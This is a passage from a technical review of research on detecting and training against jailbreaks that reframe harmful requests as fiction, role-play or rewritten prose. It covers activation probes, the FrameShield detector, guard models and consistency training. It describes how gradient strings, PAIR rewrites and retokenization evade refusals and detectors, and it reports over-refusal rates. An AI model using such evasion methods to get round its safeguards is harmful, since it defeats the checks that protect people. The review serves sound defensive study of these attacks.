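On Mistral, the probe fired on every harmful prompt, yet the gate did little to stop attacks framed as fiction and made role-play attacks more successful. Sending a fixed refusal whenever the probe fired would have stopped all of them. Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge that the gate does no better than this simple rule on Falcon-Mamba, too. They present the gate mainly as evidence that the direction controls refusal.

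The figures also depend on short answers of 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. When Falcon-Mamba wrote 256 tokens, role-play attacks succeeded 55.0% of the time despite the gate, and most of the gated answers were incoherent. No steering strength gave both coherent text and good protection at that length.

On harmless prompts like those used to train the probe, Falcon-Mamba refused 12.0% with or without the gate. Steering every prompt, instead of only those the probe flagged, raised this to 86.0%. On a harder set of harmless prompts, the gated model refused 46.3%. The probe flagged only 21% of these prompts, so at least 25 percentage points of the refusal rate came from the model's own over-refusal.

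Against gradient attacks, which append an optimised string to the request, the gate lowered the success rate from 22.0% to 6.0% on Falcon-Mamba and from 41.0% to 18.0% on Mistral. Bosco and Srinivasan then optimised the attack string against the gate. On Falcon-Mamba, the probe still fired on all 100 prompts and the success rate was 1.0%. On Mistral, measured by a stricter judge, the success rate against the gate rose from 3.7% to 15.3%, close to the 17.7% that the ordinary gradient attack reached with no gate.

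Another string, optimised to fool the probe, stopped it from firing at all. Scoring each token separately fixed this, because an added string can't lower the scores of the harmful words before it. Bosco and Srinivasan note that the fix does not cover an attacker who rewrites the harmful content, which they regard as changing the request. A reframing attack can rewrite that content and keep the goal, so for reframing attacks this gap matters more than the results on appended strings.

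### Telling the two explanations apart

A direct test would vary wording and setting separately, and record both the harm signal at the end of each request and the model's answer. If wording is the cause, the harm signal should fall when the triggering cues are removed, and restoring the signal should bring back refusals. If the model recognises harm without refusing, the signal should stay high in the requests it answers. Adding more of the harmfulness direction should then have little effect, while adding the refusal direction should make it refuse.

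The amount added along the harm direction should match the drop that the framing caused, because adding too much makes models refuse even harmless requests. The direction should also be derived from neutrally worded harmful prompts and alarmingly worded harmless ones, since otherwise a drop in the signal might only mean that the alarming wording is gone. Testing harmless requests in the same framings would show whether the framing itself changes the signal.

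None of these studies combines all of this, and their results on reframing attacks conflict. Zhao and colleagues could still detect harm in most persuasion prompts on Qwen2, while Chua and colleagues found a low harm signal in PAIR's rewritten prompts on Llama. Both attacks reword the request in fluent prose, but the studies used different models and measurements as well as different attacks, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflict.

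## Detecting a suspicious framing inside the model

Signals of harm and refusal in a model's activations give mixed results on reframed requests. Farzam and colleagues instead look for the framing itself, reasoning that jailbreaks present their goals differently from harmless prompts, so an unusual framing is a warning sign whatever the goal. They built GoalFrameBench, a corpus of prompts; ReDAct, a small network that splits a model's activations into a goal part and a framing part; and FrameShield, a detector that scores the framing part.

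### The corpus

GoalFrameBench starts from harmful prompts that PAIR had reframed and from harmless goals in public benchmarks. GPT-4.1 then rewrote each prompt up to ten times with a new framing and up to ten times with a new goal. Adding the plain requests brought the total to 6,269 prompts.

ReDAct learns from pairs of these prompts. Of these pairs, 86,824 share a goal but differ in framing, and 89,419 share a framing but differ in goal. The training data indicate which of the two each pair shares, but not whether either prompt is harmful.

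### Splitting the activations in two

ReDAct takes the activations $\Phi$ from one layer of a language model, whose weights stay fixed, and turns them into two shorter lists of numbers, $g$ for the goal and $f$ for the framing. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_G+\mathcal{L}_F+\lambda_{o}\,\overline{\langle g_i,f_i\rangle^2}+\lambda_{r}\,\overline{\lVert \hat h(g_i,f_i)-\Phi_i\rVert^2}$$

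The bars denote averages over prompts, and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

$\mathcal{L}_G$ and $\mathcal{L}_F$ are contrastive losses. The one for framing is

$$\mathcal{L}_F=-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{\langle f_i,f_i^+\rangle/\tau}}{e^{\langle f_i,f_i^+\rangle/\tau}+\sum_{j} m_{ij}\,e^{\langle f_i,f_j\rangle/\tau}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of pairs in a batch, and $f_i^+$ belongs to a prompt with the same framing as prompt $i$ but a different goal. The factor $m_{ij}$ is 1 if prompt $j$ has a different framing and 0 otherwise, and $\tau$ is a constant, set to 0.1. Suppose a prompt's similarity to its partner is 0.8, and its similarity to the only other prompt, which has a different framing, is 0.6. The fraction is $e^8/(e^8+e^6)=0.88$ and the loss is 0.13. If the other prompt were as similar as the partner, the fraction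 would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. Training therefore moves prompts with the same framing closer together and prompts with different framings apart. $\mathcal{L}_G$ does the same for goals.

The term with $\lambda_o$ is the orthogonality loss, which pushes the two lists for each prompt towards being perpendicular. This discourages ReDAct from producing the same list twice, but it doesn't stop the lists from sharing information. For example, $g=(a,0)$ and $f=(0,a)$ are always perpendicular, but both contain $a$. Farzam and colleagues also tried an adversarial classifier to reduce the overlap further.

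The last term is the reconstruction loss. A second small network, $\hat h$, rebuilds the original activations from $g$ and $f$, and the loss grows with its error. Without this term, ReDAct could discard any information that the contrastive losses don't depend on.

Farzam and colleagues prove that each list completely identifies its own factor when data is unlimited and $\tau$ approaches zero. The theorem doesn't imply that a list excludes information about the other factor. The researchers don't want complete separation anyway, because some goals and framings don't fit together in a sensible prompt.

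### Scoring a framing

FrameShield takes about 1,200 harmless prompts as its reference and computes the average $\mu$ of their framing lists. It then finds the directions $u_1,u_2,\dots$ in which these lists vary, ordered from the largest variance $\lambda_1$ downwards. The score of a new prompt $x$ is

$$s(x)=\sum_{k=r+1}^{d}\frac{\big(u_k^{\top}(f(x)-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $d$ is the length of the list and $r$ is the number of leading directions that together account for 80% of the variance. The score ignores those leading directions. In each of the others, it measures how far the prompt lies from the average relative to the usual spread.

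For example, if three directions have variances 8, 1 and 1, the first accounts for 80% of the variance, so the score leaves it out. A prompt that deviates from the average by 4, 1.5 and 2 scores $1.5^2+2^2=6.25$. If the harmless lists follow a bell curve, 95% of harmless prompts score below 5.99, and FrameShield flags anything above that. A prompt that deviates by 12, 0.5 and 0.5 scores only 0.5 and passes, although it is much further from the average. Harmless framings vary a lot in the first direction, so a large deviation there is not suspicious.

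One version of FrameShield uses the model's last layer, and the other uses the layer in the second half of the model that best separates 125 harmful prompts from 125 harmless ones. Training ReDAct on one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about four hours on a single high-end processor, and scoring a prompt afterwards takes little compute.

### Results against JBShield

The main comparison is with *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier detector that uses two directions in the model's activations. The "toxic" direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak" direction separates jailbreaks from plain harmful prompts. JBShield flags a prompt only if it matches both directions closely enough, so a flag requires signs of both a harmful goal and manipulation.

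In its original tests on nine attacks and five models, JBShield averaged 0.95 accuracy after calibration on 30 prompts of each type. PAIR was harder to detect than most attacks, with an accuracy of 0.84 on Mistral-7B. The harmless prompts in these tests were ordinary instructions, so the results don't show how JBShield treats harmless fiction. It did much worse on GoalFrameBench, where many harmless prompts are set in stories or role-plays. Each cell below gives accuracy, then F1, which falls with both missed attacks and false alarms.

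| Model | JBShield | FrameShield, last layer | FrameShield, selected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.69 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.79 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.69 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.65 |
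| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.94 / 0.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.89 / 0.87 |

The selected-layer version is more accurate than JBShield on all eight models, though only by 0.01 on Llama3-8B. Its F1 score is lower than JBShield's on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. It is also less accurate than the last-layer version on these two models, which Farzam and colleagues attribute to difficulty training ReDAct on some of those models' layers.

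Farzam and colleagues don't report false alarms, but accuracy and F1 together reveal them. Let $c$ be the share of all test prompts that are harmful and flagged, and $e$ the share that the detector gets wrong. Accuracy is $1-e$ and F1 is $2c/(2c+e)$, so

$$c=\frac{F_1\,e}{2(1-F_1)}$$

For the last-layer version on Llama2-7B, this gives $c=0.70\times0.42/0.60=0.49$. The eight models' figures are consistent only if about half of the test prompts were harmful. The detector therefore caught nearly all the harmful prompts, and nearly all its errors were false alarms. These false alarms made up about 41% of all prompts, or roughly 80% of the harmless ones. On Vicuna-7B and Qwen2-0.5B, the false-alarm rate among harmless prompts was about 65%.

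A threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts should not do this. Perhaps the harmless lists do not follow a bell curve, or 1,200 prompts are too few to estimate the small variances the score divides by. The selected-layer version is better calibrated. On Qwen2.5-7B, it caught more than 90% of harmful prompts and flagged fewer than 10% of harmless ones.

### Two requests in the same story

Suppose two prompts have the same framing, but one has a harmful goal and the other a harmless one. A detector that saw only the framing would give both the same score, so it would flag both or neither and be right about one of them. Its accuracy on such pairs would be 50%. Even if it classified every other prompt correctly, it could reach 94% accuracy overall only if such pairs made up at most 12% of the test prompts.

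GoalFrameBench should contain many such pairs, because Farzam and colleagues made its framed harmless prompts by replacing the goals of harmful ones. In their published examples, almost the same film-script scenario is used for cheating in exams and for protecting one's work from piracy. An accuracy of 94% is therefore hard to explain by framing alone.

The framing list still contains some information about the goal. Farzam and colleagues measure this with $\eta^2$, the share of the variation in a list that a prompt's goal or framing explains. On seven of the models, the framing explains 22% to 29% of the variation in the framing list, and the goal explains 18% to 20%. The gap is wider in the goal list, where the goal explains 30% to 44% and the framing explains 14% to 24%. With many different goals, $\eta^2$ would be above zero even for random numbers, and they report no chance level to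 subtract.

The paper gives two sets of values for Mistral-7B. In the main text, framing explains 23% of the framing list and the goal explains 19%. In the appendix, the figures are 25% and 26%, so the framing list would reflect the goal slightly more than the framing. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, and the appendix still states that each list is consistently more strongly tied to its own factor.

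Choosing the layer where the scores of harmful and harmless prompts differ most could make the leakage worse, because that difference can be larger when a layer's framing list contains more of the goal.

The detector may also be picking up a difference in the instructions GPT-4.1 followed when writing the prompts. GPT-4.1 was told to leave the goal unstated when it wrote new framings and to make it explicit when it wrote new goals. If harmless prompts came more often from the second instruction, the detector could distinguish them from harmful ones by how openly each prompt states its goal. That would be a difference in framing, but one created by how the corpus was built. Farzam and colleagues have not released the full corpus, so nobody else can check for this.

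### Unfamiliar goals

Farzam and colleagues argue that FrameShield should also work on new kinds of goal because it relies on framing. To test this, they left some categories of goal out of the harmless reference set and ran the detector on them. They don't say whether they also retrained ReDAct without those categories.

| Model | Last layer: familiar | Last layer: unfamiliar | Selected layer: familiar | Selected layer: unfamiliar |
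|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.76 / 0.69 | 0.83 / 0.69 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.69 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.72 / 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.73 / 0.64 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.85 | 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.59 / 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.76 / 0.69 | 0.83 / 0.69 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.83 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.80 / 0.63 |
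| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.65 / 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.72 |

Farzam and colleagues describe the differences as relatively small in most cases, but the selected-layer version fell from 0.94 to 0.65 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.81 to 0.59 on Vicuna-13B.

The increases elsewhere don't necessarily mean better detection. By the same calculation as before, about two-thirds of the unfamiliar prompts in the last-layer tests were harmful, compared with about one-third in the selected-layer tests. A detector could therefore score 0.67 by flagging every prompt in the last-layer tests or none in the selected-layer tests. On Llama2-7B, the score rose from 0.58 to 0.69 with the last-layer version, which flagged around 90% of the harmless prompts.

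The drop on Qwen2.5-7B comes almost entirely from false alarms. The detector still caught over 90% of the harmful prompts, but it now flagged about half of the harmless ones. False alarms also rose considerably on Llama2-7B, Qwen3-4B and both Vicuna models. A detector that measures only framing should not flag a harmless request because its subject is new. Either the score responds to the goal, or new subjects bring new scenarios. Either way, anyone who deployed FrameShield would have to keep its reference set up to date with the subjects people ask about.

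### Topics and strategies

Most guards check for a harmful topic. Llama Guard, for instance, classifies a text as safe or unsafe and then assigns unsafe text to a category of harm, according to *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang and colleagues, 2025). Such a guard can miss a request in a category that the guard's training left out. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports that this happened with undisguised requests for help with gambling.

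A topic guard can also miss a familiar kind of harmful request when the framing is new. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested probes that read Gemini's activations for signs of cyber misuse. The probe chosen for further study missed 9% of plain attack prompts but 42% of attack prompts that another model had rewritten as narratives. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given written instructions and read the text itself, missed 9% of the plain prompts and 21% of the rewritten ones.

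In Farzam and colleagues' tests on prompts from PAIR, Llama Guard scored between 0.53 and 0.76, and the last-layer FrameShield scored between 0.81 and 0.97. These ranges are not comparable, because Llama Guard's accuracy and F1 match what a test set of only harmful prompts would produce, while FrameShield's fit a set of mostly harmless ones.

A detector can instead look for the manipulation strategy. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues sorted jailbreak techniques into seven families, including one for persuasion and one for impersonation and fiction. They collected attacks by 48 students on a small Italian model and gave GPT-5 the users' messages from 91 successful ones. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% as jailbreak attempts without the list of techniques and 78.0% with it. With the list, it recognised 13 attacks it had otherwise missed and missed two it had otherwise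 recognised.

GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques. Of the seven families of technique, it identified 22% of those present when it didn't have the list and 26% when it did. The list may therefore have improved detection more by making GPT-5 generally suspicious than by helping it recognise particular techniques. The test can't rule this out because it included no harmless conversations, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

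False alarms are the main difficulty for these guards, since novelists, researchers and security testers use the same framings honestly. Requiring signs of both a harmful topic and manipulation, as JBShield does, should reduce them. If a topic guard and a strategy guard each catch 90% of attacks and flag 10% of harmless prompts, and their errors are independent, requiring both to flag a prompt would catch 81% of attacks with 1% false alarms. Requiring only one to flag it would catch 99% of attacks, but with 19% false alarms. The stricter rule misses any attack that either guard misses, which is a weakness because reframing attacks tend to hide the topic.

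### What a fair test requires

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes adaptive attacks that bypassed 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% for most. JBShield was not among them, but *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) found that it also failed against an attack designed for it.

Nasr and colleagues argue that a fair test of a defence uses adaptive attacks with plenty of computing power, from both skilled people and automated search. People should also check apparent successes by hand, because automated judges make mistakes that a search can exploit. A later attack may still break a defence that passes such a test.

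Farzam and colleagues did not test FrameShield against an adaptive attack. Their harmful prompts came from PAIR and GPT-4.1, which received no feedback from FrameShield, so the prompts were not tailored to avoid framings it would flag as unusual. The language models they used were also small, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, and it is unknown how well the method would work on much larger ones.

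A detector also needs testing on the harmless requests it is most likely to confuse with attacks. For FrameShield, these are harmless requests in the same stories and roles as the harmful ones, with the false-alarm rate for those pairs reported separately. In the Gemini tests, the selected probe flagged 7% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. The test prompts came from different sources than the prompts used to set the threshold, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by learning the quirks of one collection.

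Low false-alarm rates matter because attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches every attack but also flags 5% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would raise 1,000 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones, so 98% of its alarms would be false. A developer could use these alarms to trigger a closer check, but hardly to block requests. The Gemini researchers found that passing only the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model gave fewer errors than using the probe alone.

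Activation monitoring can work on large models if it has enough data. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the activations of a model with 501 billion parameters, using over a million labeled passages from recorded agent sessions. At a threshold that flagged at most 5% of difficult harmless sessions, the classifier caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%. Unlike FrameShield, the classifier learned from examples labeled as harmful or harmless, and it covers only cyber misuse.

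Alfano and colleagues also replayed adaptive attacks on the underlying model. They counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it by the end of the answer, and the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. In a replay, however, the attacker cannot respond to the new defence. The Gemini researchers, whose work contributed to the probes Google now runs on its public models, report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

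## Training a model to answer the same under every framing

Consistency training changes the model so that it treats a wrapped request (one placed inside a framing) as it treats the plain one, whereas a detector like FrameShield leaves the model unchanged and tries to catch suspicious prompts. The aim is invariance, meaning the output stays the same when an irrelevant part of the input changes. For example, an image classifier should still recognise a cat in a rotated photo. Likewise, a model that refuses to explain a fraud should also refuse when the explanation is for a novel, as long as that framing doesn't change the harm.

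This training uses the model's own refusals of plain requests, so nobody has to write them. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to jailbreaks and to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. In both cases the model responds well to the plain prompt and badly once someone adds a few sentences.

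### One pair, two kinds of training

Suppose the plain prompt asks for 2 + 2 and offers the choices 4 and 5. The wrapped prompt starts with the user's opinion that the answer is 5, then asks the same question.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which other researchers had developed to reduce biased reasoning, works on the model's output. The model first answers the plain prompt with "4". Developers then fine-tune it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. If the user's opinion has lowered the probability of "4" to 0.4, the loss is $-\log 0.4=0.92$. Raising the probability to 0.95 reduces the loss to 0.05. For a harmful request, the training target is the model's refusal of the plain version.

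Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, works on the model's activations while it reads the prompt. Its loss is

$$\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}})-\mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $h_{\theta,t,l}(p)$ stands for the activations at token $t$ and layer $l$ when a model with weights $\theta$ reads prompt $p$. The average runs over all layers and over the tokens that the two prompts share. The weights $\theta_{\text{init}}$ are those from before training, and sg ("stop gradient") marks the second term as a fixed target.

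Suppose a layer has two activations per token, and the plain and wrapped prompts share two tokens. If the plain prompt gives $(3,1)$ and $(0,2)$ and the wrapped prompt gives $(2,3)$ and $(0,1)$, the squared distances are 5 and 1, so the loss is their mean, 3. Training pushes this loss towards zero without using any example answers.

The shared tokens are the longest ending that both prompts have in common. In the arithmetic example the opinion comes first, so the whole question counts as shared. If the user had added a sentence after the question, the shared tokens might be only the marker that ends the prompt. Training on all positions had made the model behave erratically.

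Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching activations could help. They gave Gemma 2 2B questions with a wrong opinion attached and overwrote its activations with those from the same questions without the opinion. The model then avoided the wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer raised the rate to 65%.

### Results on jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models and the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. They wrapped harmful requests from HarmBench in role-play, added text before or after them, or hid them in long lists of harmless requests. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

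They compared the two methods with ordinary fine-tuning on an older model's answers to the plain requests, and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the answer to the plain prompt more likely relative to the answer the model had given to the wrapped one. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last two columns show how often the model answered harmless prompts that look harmful.

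| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Answered, XSTest | Answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, which imitate the style of jailbreaks. Those prompts are unlike ordinary traffic, and some BCT runs with milder settings refused fewer of them. Irpan and colleagues also left out the harmless examples that developers usually add to prevent over-refusal, so the model could refuse fewer harmless prompts in practice.

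Fine-tuning on the older model's answers gave a better balance on WildJailbreak, which weakens the case for using the model's own fresh answers. The clearest advantage of fresh answers is that if a developer changes the policy on what to refuse, the model can generate new training targets, so nobody has to rewrite an old collection.

On the Gemma models, BCT again beat ACT at stopping attacks. The table gives attack success on ClearHarm.

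| Model | No training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |

ACT cost these models almost nothing on harmless prompts. Both Gemma 3 models answered every harmless WildJailbreak prompt after ACT, slightly more than before.

### Why training on outputs did better

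The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally. Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong answer 67.8% of the time before training, 80.1% after ACT and 79.5% after BCT. The methods seem to work differently, though. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, BCT increased the distance that ACT minimises, and ACT barely reduced the loss that BCT minimises.

ACT may do worse than BCT on jailbreaks partly because it uses only the ending that the prompts share. When a jailbreak adds text after the request, that shared ending has very few tokens, and Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes ACT less effective. BCT doesn't have this limit because it compares answers.

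The length of the answer may matter too. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, but a harmful answer can run to hundreds of tokens, and while generating each one the model can still attend to the wrapper, whose activations ACT does not train. BCT, by contrast, trains every token of the refusal directly. Irpan and colleagues mention a similar problem in the overwriting experiment, where some of the remaining errors may have occurred because the model still attended to the user's opinion while generating its answer.

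They also suggest that a model trained with ACT recognises fewer unsafe prompts but makes fewer mistakes about harmless ones, which fits the tables. Nobody has tested these explanations separately. Using both methods at once on Gemini gave an average attack success rate of 6.6%, no better than the 5.7% from BCT alone.

### Training on the model's own attempts

BCT shows the model a finished refusal. It never shows the model what to do after starting to comply. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model write its own answer to the wrapped prompt at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model, which reads only the plain prompt, then scores each token:

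$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x)-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_T$ the frozen copy, $\tilde x$ the wrapped prompt, $x$ the plain one and $y_t$ the token at position $t$ of the answer. Suppose the model in the arithmetic example gives "5" a probability of 0.6 and the copy gives it 0.02. An answer of "5" then scores $\log 30=3.4$, and training makes it less likely, while an answer of "4" scores $\log(0.4/0.98)=-0.9$, and training makes it more likely. The average score is $0.6\times3.4-0.4\times0.9=1.7$, and it falls to zero only when the two models give the same probabilities.

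Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 harmful requests that PAIR had reframed, then tested them on 100 others. Before training, attacks succeeded on 32% to 38% of the test requests. After training, they succeeded on at most 1% with the on-policy method and at most 4% with BCT.

The difference was larger when an attacker could adapt. Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to attack each defended model separately. The attacks succeeded on 97% of held-out requests against the untrained models. Against BCT, they succeeded on about 12% for Qwen3-4B and 4% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0% and 1% against the on-policy method. The paper gives inconsistent averages for the attacks' success against BCT: 5% in the results section, an implied 13% in the abstract, and 87% in the introduction. Only the 5% fits the figures for individual models.

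BCT also badly damaged OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model's accuracy fell below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, while the on-policy version kept much more of its ability. Some of the damage may come from the training settings. The BCT runs for jailbreaks used a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times higher and went through the 100 requests five to nine times, whereas Irpan and colleagues went through their data once.

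### Whether attention to the wrapper causes compliance

Consistency training could also target the parts of the model through which the wrapper affects the answer, if researchers knew which parts those were. Attention is an obvious candidate because a language model uses it to draw on earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, which weight those tokens differently. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) suspected that a jailbreak works by shifting attention from the request to the wrapper.

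The researchers placed 200 harmful requests in four jailbreak wrappers and two harmless ones, and tested them on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the requests that it refused without a wrapper. The jailbreak wrappers drew the model's attention away from the request, but to the same extent whether it complied or refused, so the amount of attention does not explain the outcome.

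Next, they sampled 100 answers to a single wrapped request, so only chance could explain why some complied and others refused. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, a simple probe could predict the outcome from activations during the first ten tokens of the answer. However, the model may already have started writing a refusal by then, which makes this evidence weaker.

Finally, they switched off individual attention heads. Removing a few carefully chosen heads substantially reduced compliance with held-out jailbreaks and barely changed answers to harmless instructions. Weakening the same heads had small and inconsistent effects. Attention therefore does play a part, but its effect depends on what particular heads pass on, which can't be captured by measuring total attention to the wrapper.

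Gautam and colleagues also trained models to keep the same attention pattern on the shared text whether or not a wrapper surrounds it. The table shows attack success on ClearHarm, measured with 100 prompts per model.

| Model | Before | BCT | Attention training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 51% | 61% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49% | 51% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 27% | 31% |
| Qwen3 4B | 6% | 8% | 27% |
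| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 34% | 30% |

In Gautam and colleagues' tests, attention training halved the jailbreak success rate on the Gemma models but made Qwen3 4B, which had refused almost everything, much easier to jailbreak. BCT had hardly any effect, although Irpan and colleagues had used it to cut the rate on Gemma 3 27B from 76.4% to 11.0%. Gautam and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, on examples built from 65 to 175 harmful requests per model. Han and colleagues got strong protection from BCT with similarly modest resources, so the intensity of the training may matter more than the amount of data.

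This comparison can't show whether BCT or ACT is better against jailbreaks. One table in the paper lists the same jailbreak results for both, but according to the note on another table, ACT was not evaluated on jailbreaks.

### A change that cannot alter the meaning

All these methods assume that the wrapper makes no difference to the right answer, which is debatable for a story or a stated reason. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, studied a case where the assumption holds by construction. They left the text of the prompt alone and changed only how the software cuts it into tokens. A model that normally reads "river" as one token might get "riv" and "er" instead. If $z$ is the text, $t$ any way of cutting it up and $x$ an answer, then the probability that $x$ is the right answer satisfies

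$$\mu(x\mid t)=\mu(x\mid z)$$

since $t$ always spells out $z$. Wolf and colleagues prove that training on such prompts leaves the lowest achievable loss unchanged, as long as the answers keep their normal tokens. Invariance therefore costs a perfect model nothing. With a fictional framing, the equation is only an assumption.

Real models can answer differently even when the same text is split into different tokens. OLMo-2-7B, an open model, answered 40.0% of 200 harmful requests after a search for the most effective splits. An attacker needs direct control over the tokens, so the method works mainly on open models.

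After output-level consistency training, a fresh search against the trained model succeeded on 2.0% of the requests. After training that matched activations at the last token of the prompt, the search succeeded on 3.8%. Activation-level training can therefore be about as effective as output-level training, even when applied at a single token position. The refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound harmful stayed between 6% and 7% throughout, although every trained version of Llama-3.2-3B refused more of them than the model did before this training.

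The training set needed harmful requests. When Wolf and colleagues trained on only harmless ones, the attack still succeeded 31.5% of the time, even though training had removed about three quarters of the distance between the final-layer activations for normal and recut harmful prompts. Bringing activations closer together is not enough to stop the attack if the remaining difference affects refusal.

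Results from a probe for refusal support this reading. The probe detected every harmful prompt with normal tokens but only 31.7% of the attacked ones. Its detection rate on attacked prompts was 92.1% after output-level training on harmful and harmless requests, but 33.3% after training on harmless requests alone. When Wolf and colleagues added the refusal direction to the original model's activations in 80 successful attacks, the model refused in 78.7% of them, so the attack had kept the refusal signal from arising but the model could still act on it.

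### Which answer to copy

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to reframed requests as it responds to the plain request, whether or not that response is safe. Irpan and colleagues warn that this can make a model consistently unsafe, so they removed every pair in which the model answered the plain request. Their training therefore gives no direct protection against harmful requests that the model never learned to refuse. Han and colleagues' method has the same limit, because the model learns only to match what a frozen copy already does.

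Developers can't always tell which version of a request is the plain one. In Yuan and colleagues' test, for example, o3 refused only one of two requests for the same hazardous information. The answers would match if the model refused both requests or answered both, so the developer has to decide whether that information is acceptable to give.

When a request is harmless, the model should help under any framing, but the form of its answer should follow the request. If a user asks for a poem explaining photosynthesis, a model trained to copy its answer to the plain request would wrongly return prose. Irpan and colleagues avoid this problem by training only on refusals, but they acknowledge that a model may learn to ignore too much. Their training data also contain no stories or role-plays that deserve an answer, which could be one reason for the rise in over-refusal. Adding harmless requests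 in the same framings, paired with the model's normal answers, would address this.

Some framings should also change whether the model answers, as when a true statement about the user makes the answer less dangerous. Training the model to respond the same way with and without that statement would teach it to ignore relevant evidence.

### Rewrites with no plain request inside

A wrapper is easy to identify when it surrounds an unchanged request, but many reframing attacks rewrite the request completely, which leaves ACT almost nothing to match. BCT and on-policy training can still use such a rewrite, because they only require it to be paired with the plain request it came from. The developer has that plain request during training, but nobody supplies it once the model is in use.

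Han and colleagues define the plain request as part of the wrapped one, but their published example doesn't fit this definition. PAIR rewrites a plain request for a scam script as a request for a film scene in which a scammer deceives a victim, and the new version doesn't contain the original sentence. Qwen3-8B wrote the scene after BCT but refused after on-policy training.

That refusal is a success only if the rewrite kept the original goal. If the goal is now the scene itself, the training teaches the model to refuse a different and possibly harmless request. Developers need to check that the goal is unchanged before they train on rewrites like this, for example with the strict comparison in *DARWIN*.

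### Framings unlike those in training

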